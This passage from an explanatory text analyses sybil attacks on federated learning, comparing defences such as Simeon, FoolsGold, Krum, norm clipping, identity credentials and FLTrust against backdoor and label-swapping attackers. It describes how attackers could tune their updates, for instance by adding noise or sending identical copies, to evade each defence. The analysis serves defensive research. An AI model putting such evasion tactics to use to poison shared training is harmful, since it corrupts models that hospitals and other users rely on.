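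If new clients start with a reputation of zero, sybils have no weight at first, however many there are, but neither do honest newcomers. The server can let newcomers earn weight by scoring their models for a trial period without using them, as the streaming version of Credibility Propagation does with new sensors. With the average that keeps 90% of the old score each round, a newcomer's reputation passes 0.5 after seven good rounds.

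Sybils can also behave well for seven rounds before they attack. *SybilGuard* (Yu, 2008), which presents a defence for peer-to-peer networks, gives this as the reason reputation based on past behaviour isn't enough. The attack typically does much more harm than the earlier good behaviour helped. For example, destroying somebody's backup harms the victim more than storing it helped them. In federated learning, good behaviour may take even less effort, since sybils can share the work of training one honest model.

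For its first 100 cycles in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, a new identity therefore can't coordinate the averaging of models or vote on the most important decisions. These restrictions don't limit the weight given to its own model, which depends on its reputation and how much data it has. Under the update formula, five accepted rounds raise a newcomer's reputation from 0.5 to 0.87, about the same as the established honest participants in the system's test, who had just over 0.85.

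That test added 300 sybils to 1,000 honest participants. It measured how often the network voted correctly to accept or reject a new model, not how accurate the trained model was. The table gives the results, which do not include repeated runs.

| How the network weights votes | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| By reputation | 84.2% |
| Equally, with a puzzle for each new identity | 62.8% |
| By a fixed initial stake | 47.6% |

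If every honest participant has a reputation of 0.85, the sybils hold about 15% of the voting weight. That is too little to block a model alone, because acceptance requires 67%. But if they all vote against a good model, it needs support from 79% of honest voters instead of 67%. The puzzle took five seconds of processor time, so an attacker could create 300 identities in only 25 minutes, an example of Douceur's second limit. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could build up reputation before attacking, but leaves the formal analysis to future work.

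### Ten sybils against Simeon

Malecki and colleagues regard robustness to sybils as a key advantage of Simeon, and tested it with the red-car backdoor. For the first 29 rounds, two of the 20 clients were Byzantine. Ten more Byzantine clients joined at round 30, making 12 of 30 for the rest of the 250 rounds. Every Byzantine client shrank its malicious updates to a third of their length, as in the main backdoor test.

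The backdoor didn't take hold under Simeon. After the sybils arrived, the 12 attackers generally had less than 6% of the final weight between them, although they made up 40% of the clients. Final weights are proportional to one over the variance, so an attacker's variance must have been at least ten times an honest client's:

$$\frac{12/v_{\text{attacker}}}{12/v_{\text{attacker}} + 18/v_{\text{honest}}} < 0.06 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{v_{\text{attacker}}}{v_{\text{honest}}} > 10.4.$$

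The attackers were thus more than three times as far from the estimate as a typical honest client. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a 40% group that sends one model gets only about 8% of the final weight when that model is three honest spreads away, but nearly all of it at one spread. So Simeon excluded these sybils because their models were far away, and the same number of sybils could have succeeded with closer models.

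The test also doesn't support the claim that Simeon withstands sybils in "an overwhelming number", because it had only 12 attackers against 18 honest clients. Seven more attackers would have made a majority, and the weight formula predicts that the backdoored models would then have taken over. Malecki and colleagues assume that any number of clients can join, so the attacker could easily have registered seven more.

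The other rules all did worse. Krum and Bulyan failed to block the backdoor, the median became vulnerable once sybils were added, and federated averaging stopped training properly. Malecki and colleagues write that averaging failed "as before", but it had done well in their earlier backdoor test, when up to six of 20 clients were malicious.

They blame the failure of Krum and Bulyan on f, the assumed number of attackers, which the server left at 2. This is partly fair for Bulyan, but its guarantee requires at least 51 clients for 12 attackers and there were only 30, so no value of f could have covered all 12. Krum's condition on the number of clients would have held with f = 12, since 30 is more than 2 × 12 + 2. But a correct f probably wouldn't have helped, because Krum had already failed in the main backdoor test with only two attackers and f set correctly. If the 12 attackers had sent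 identical models, Krum would have selected one of them at any distance below about 2.2 times the honest spread with f = 2, and below about 2.3 times with f = 12.

The way the test divided the data also makes its results hard to interpret. When the sybils joined, Malecki and colleagues split the same 50,000 training images among 30 clients instead of 20. Each honest client's share therefore shrank from 2,500 images to about 1,667, and the ten sybils received a third of all the data. Real sybils wouldn't take data away from honest clients. Some of the accuracy loss under the other rules may come from this change, though Simeon's honest clients also had less data.

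### Penalising similarity

FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2020, does the opposite of Simeon by giving less weight to clients that send similar updates. It assumes that sybils send similar updates because they serve one goal, while honest clients' updates differ because their data differ. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds and gives a low weight to any two clients whose totals point in nearly the same direction.

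A group that sends identical copies of one model can take all the weight in Simeon, but it gets none in FoolsGold. The Welsh speaker's phone would keep its weight in FoolsGold, as long as no other client's updates resemble its own. However, honest clients with similar data look like sybils, so FoolsGold is a poor fit for IID data.

Sybils can respond by making their updates less similar. Suppose that each one takes a shared random vector and adds its own random noise, σ times as strong. The expected cosine similarity (1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones) between two sybils is then about

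$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The cosine similarity between two sybils' updates is 0.99 for σ = 0.1, 0.92 for σ = 0.3 and 0.5 for σ = 1. Once the sybils are less similar to one another than the honest clients are, FoolsGold penalises the honest clients instead.

### Fake hospitals

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, compared FoolsGold with other rules and with an identity check. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions unevenly among ten simulated hospitals and trained a 4,225-parameter network to predict which patients would die in hospital. Sybils joined at round 10 of 50 and claimed as much data as an average hospital.

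The results are AUC scores. AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the first attack, all the sybils sent the same random vector. "Holds" means the score stayed close to what it was without an attack. Norm clipping shortens any update longer than the median to the median length before averaging.

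| Rule | 2 sybils (17%) | 5 (33%) | 10 (50%) | 15 (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.826 | 0.568 | fails | fails |
| Median | holds | 0.892 | 0.500 | fails |
| Trimmed mean | holds | holds | below 0.5 | fails |
| Krum | holds | holds | below 0.5 | fails |
| Norm clipping | holds | holds | 0.880 | 0.435 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.888 |
| Identity check, then averaging | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

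The median, the trimmed mean and Krum failed at the point their theory predicts. This happened even though the server gave the trimmed mean and Krum the true number of sybils, or the highest number each rule allows. Norm clipping still worked at exactly 50% only because the program used the lower of the two middle lengths, which belonged to an honest hospital.

Tertulino and colleagues then gave the sybils other strategies. Some added their own noise to the shared vector, and others trained normally on 5,000 real records after swapping the labels for death and survival. The next table shows the scores with ten sybils.

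| Rule | Identical vectors | Noise, σ = 0.3 | Noise, σ = 1 | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.893 | fails | 0.892 |

FoolsGold failed at σ = 1 even with only five sybils, and its score fell to 0.464. The sybils' share of the weight rose from about a third at round 10 to nearly all by round 26.

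Krum has the opposite weakness. With ten sybils and f = 8, it adds up the squared distances from each model to its ten nearest neighbours. If the sybils are identical, each has nine neighbours at distance zero, so its total is lower than any hospital's and Krum selects it. With noise of σ = 0.1, the squared distance between two sybils is about 2 × 0.01 × 4,225 ≈ 85. The real hospitals' models were evidently closer together than that, because Krum's score recovered to 0.893.

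The swapped labels did the most damage. Krum's score of 0.113 means the model ranked patients mostly in reverse. Norm clipping's score fell to 0.202 because these sybils trained the same way as real hospitals, so the length of their updates didn't give them away. FoolsGold gave them less than 4% of the weight in every round because they all learned the same reversed task. Tertulino and colleagues didn't test sybils that swap labels and also add noise, which might have kept FoolsGold from reducing their weight.

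Every rule that uses only the content of updates failed against at least one of these strategies, but the study doesn't show that every combination of such rules would fail. Norm clipping handled a minority of random vectors, and FoolsGold handled swapped labels, but nobody tested them together. Norm clipping would also have shortened the vectors in the noise attack on FoolsGold, which were far larger than honest updates.

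The study didn't test Simeon. With ten identical sybils among 20 clients, Simeon's formula favors the sybils however far their models are from the hospitals', because the sybils' models agree perfectly and the hospitals' don't. With noise at σ = 1, the sybils would be far more scattered than the hospitals and would lose their weight. Simeon should therefore behave like Krum in both cases. If so, an attacker could defeat it with identical copies, which are the sybils FoolsGold catches most easily.

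### Checking identities

In the identity check, a trusted issuer, such as a licensing board, verifies each hospital and signs a digital credential for it. A public ledger lists the approved hospitals. In each round, a hospital records a fingerprint of its model on the ledger and sends the model to the server. The server uses a model only if the sender is approved and the model matches the recorded fingerprint. It can then apply any aggregation rule to the accepted models.

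The system rejected all 15,785 sybil submissions during training, whatever they contained. Tertulino and colleagues point out that this follows from the access control, provided that the issuer is honest and its signing key is safe, the cryptography is secure, the ledger works, and the server follows the protocol. The experiment therefore confirms that the program works, but it can't measure how hard it would be to deceive a licensing board, which is what an attacker would now have to do to create a sybil.

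An approved hospital can still be malicious. Under identity checks and plain averaging, the average score fell from 0.872 to 0.746 when the largest hospital swapped its labels, and to 0.411 when the two largest did. With identity checks and the median, the scores were 0.894 and 0.893. The score also stayed at 0.893 when 5, 10 or 15 sybils tried to join, because none got in. Identity checks with the median was the only combination that held up in every test it faced, but the tests had at most two malicious hospitals among ten, and they didn't collude. The ten hospitals' records also all came from a single hospital system, and these results come from only three random seeds.

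The identity check makes the tolerated fraction count real participants again. If the issuer approves ten hospitals, the median tolerates up to four malicious clients, and an attacker must control a real hospital for each one.

Ordinary certificates, signed by the issuer and checked by the server, would exclude sybils equally well without a ledger and at almost no cost. The ledger lets the hospitals audit whom the server admitted, which matters if they don't trust its operator. Simeon already assumes an honest server, so ordinary certificates would be enough for it. In the test, the ledger added about 1% to the training time. At the prices Tertulino and colleagues assume, a round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on the main Ethereum network and $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

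### Privacy and access

Licensed hospitals are an easy case because an authority already knows all of them, but no equivalent authority exists for phone owners. A server could ask each owner for an official document, but this would exclude people without one, deter people who don't want to show one, and give up the anonymity that plain averaging allows.

Friedman and Resnick describe a way to keep part of that anonymity. An intermediary gives each person one permanent pseudonym without learning what it is:

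1. The person creates a new cryptographic key to serve as the pseudonym and disguises it by multiplying it by a random number.
2. The person signs the request with a key tied to their real identity.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has never had a pseudonym for this community, then signs the disguised key.
4. The person removes the disguise. The intermediary's signature remains valid for the key underneath.

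The server can then verify that a client has a certified pseudonym without learning the owner's name, and a client with a bad record can't get a second one. The intermediary could still guess who owns a pseudonym if it appears immediately after a request, so owners should wait a random time before using it. The method also requires someone to have already tied each key to one real person, which is the problem Douceur leaves to the authority. A permanent pseudonym also lets the server link all of a client's models over time, as any reputation system must.

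An entry fee requires no identity documents, but it excludes poorer people. In Friedman and Resnick's example, some players value money a hundred times less than others do. A wealthy player gains 1 by cheating once and returning under a new name, so only a fee of at least 100 deters them. A poor player expects to gain about 10 from an average stay, so they would never join at that fee. Puzzles have the same problem, with computing power in place of money. A puzzle that an old phone can solve in a minute takes almost no effort for someone with a thousand fast processors.

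A server can also limit how many clients it admits per round. Suppose 20 honest clients have already joined and the server admits one newcomer per round. An attacker who fills every place needs 20 rounds to match them, which gives the operator time to notice. But honest newcomers compete for the same places. If sybils make up 99 of every 100 applicants and the server picks at random, an honest applicant waits 100 rounds on average. The limit only delays the attacker's majority, unless the server also caps the total number of clients.

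A server with trusted data doesn't need client identities, because it can judge each model by its own standard. In FLTrust, a 2021 method by Cao and colleagues, the server trains its own update on a small clean dataset and scores each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's update. This lets FLTrust tolerate a malicious majority. Tertulino and colleagues object that in healthcare the server would have to hold representative patient records, which hospitals use federated learning to avoid.

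*OpenCLAW-Nexus* replaces the server's private data with a public benchmark, which several participants use to judge each update. With 20% Byzantine participants, it reached 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.1% for FLTrust. The benchmark had 5,000 labelled images, while each training participant had only 225. Labelled photographs of animals and vehicles are publicly available, but a benchmark for private messages in Welsh would be harder to assemble. If the benchmark contained too little Welsh, honest updates from the Welsh speaker's phone would again receive low scores.
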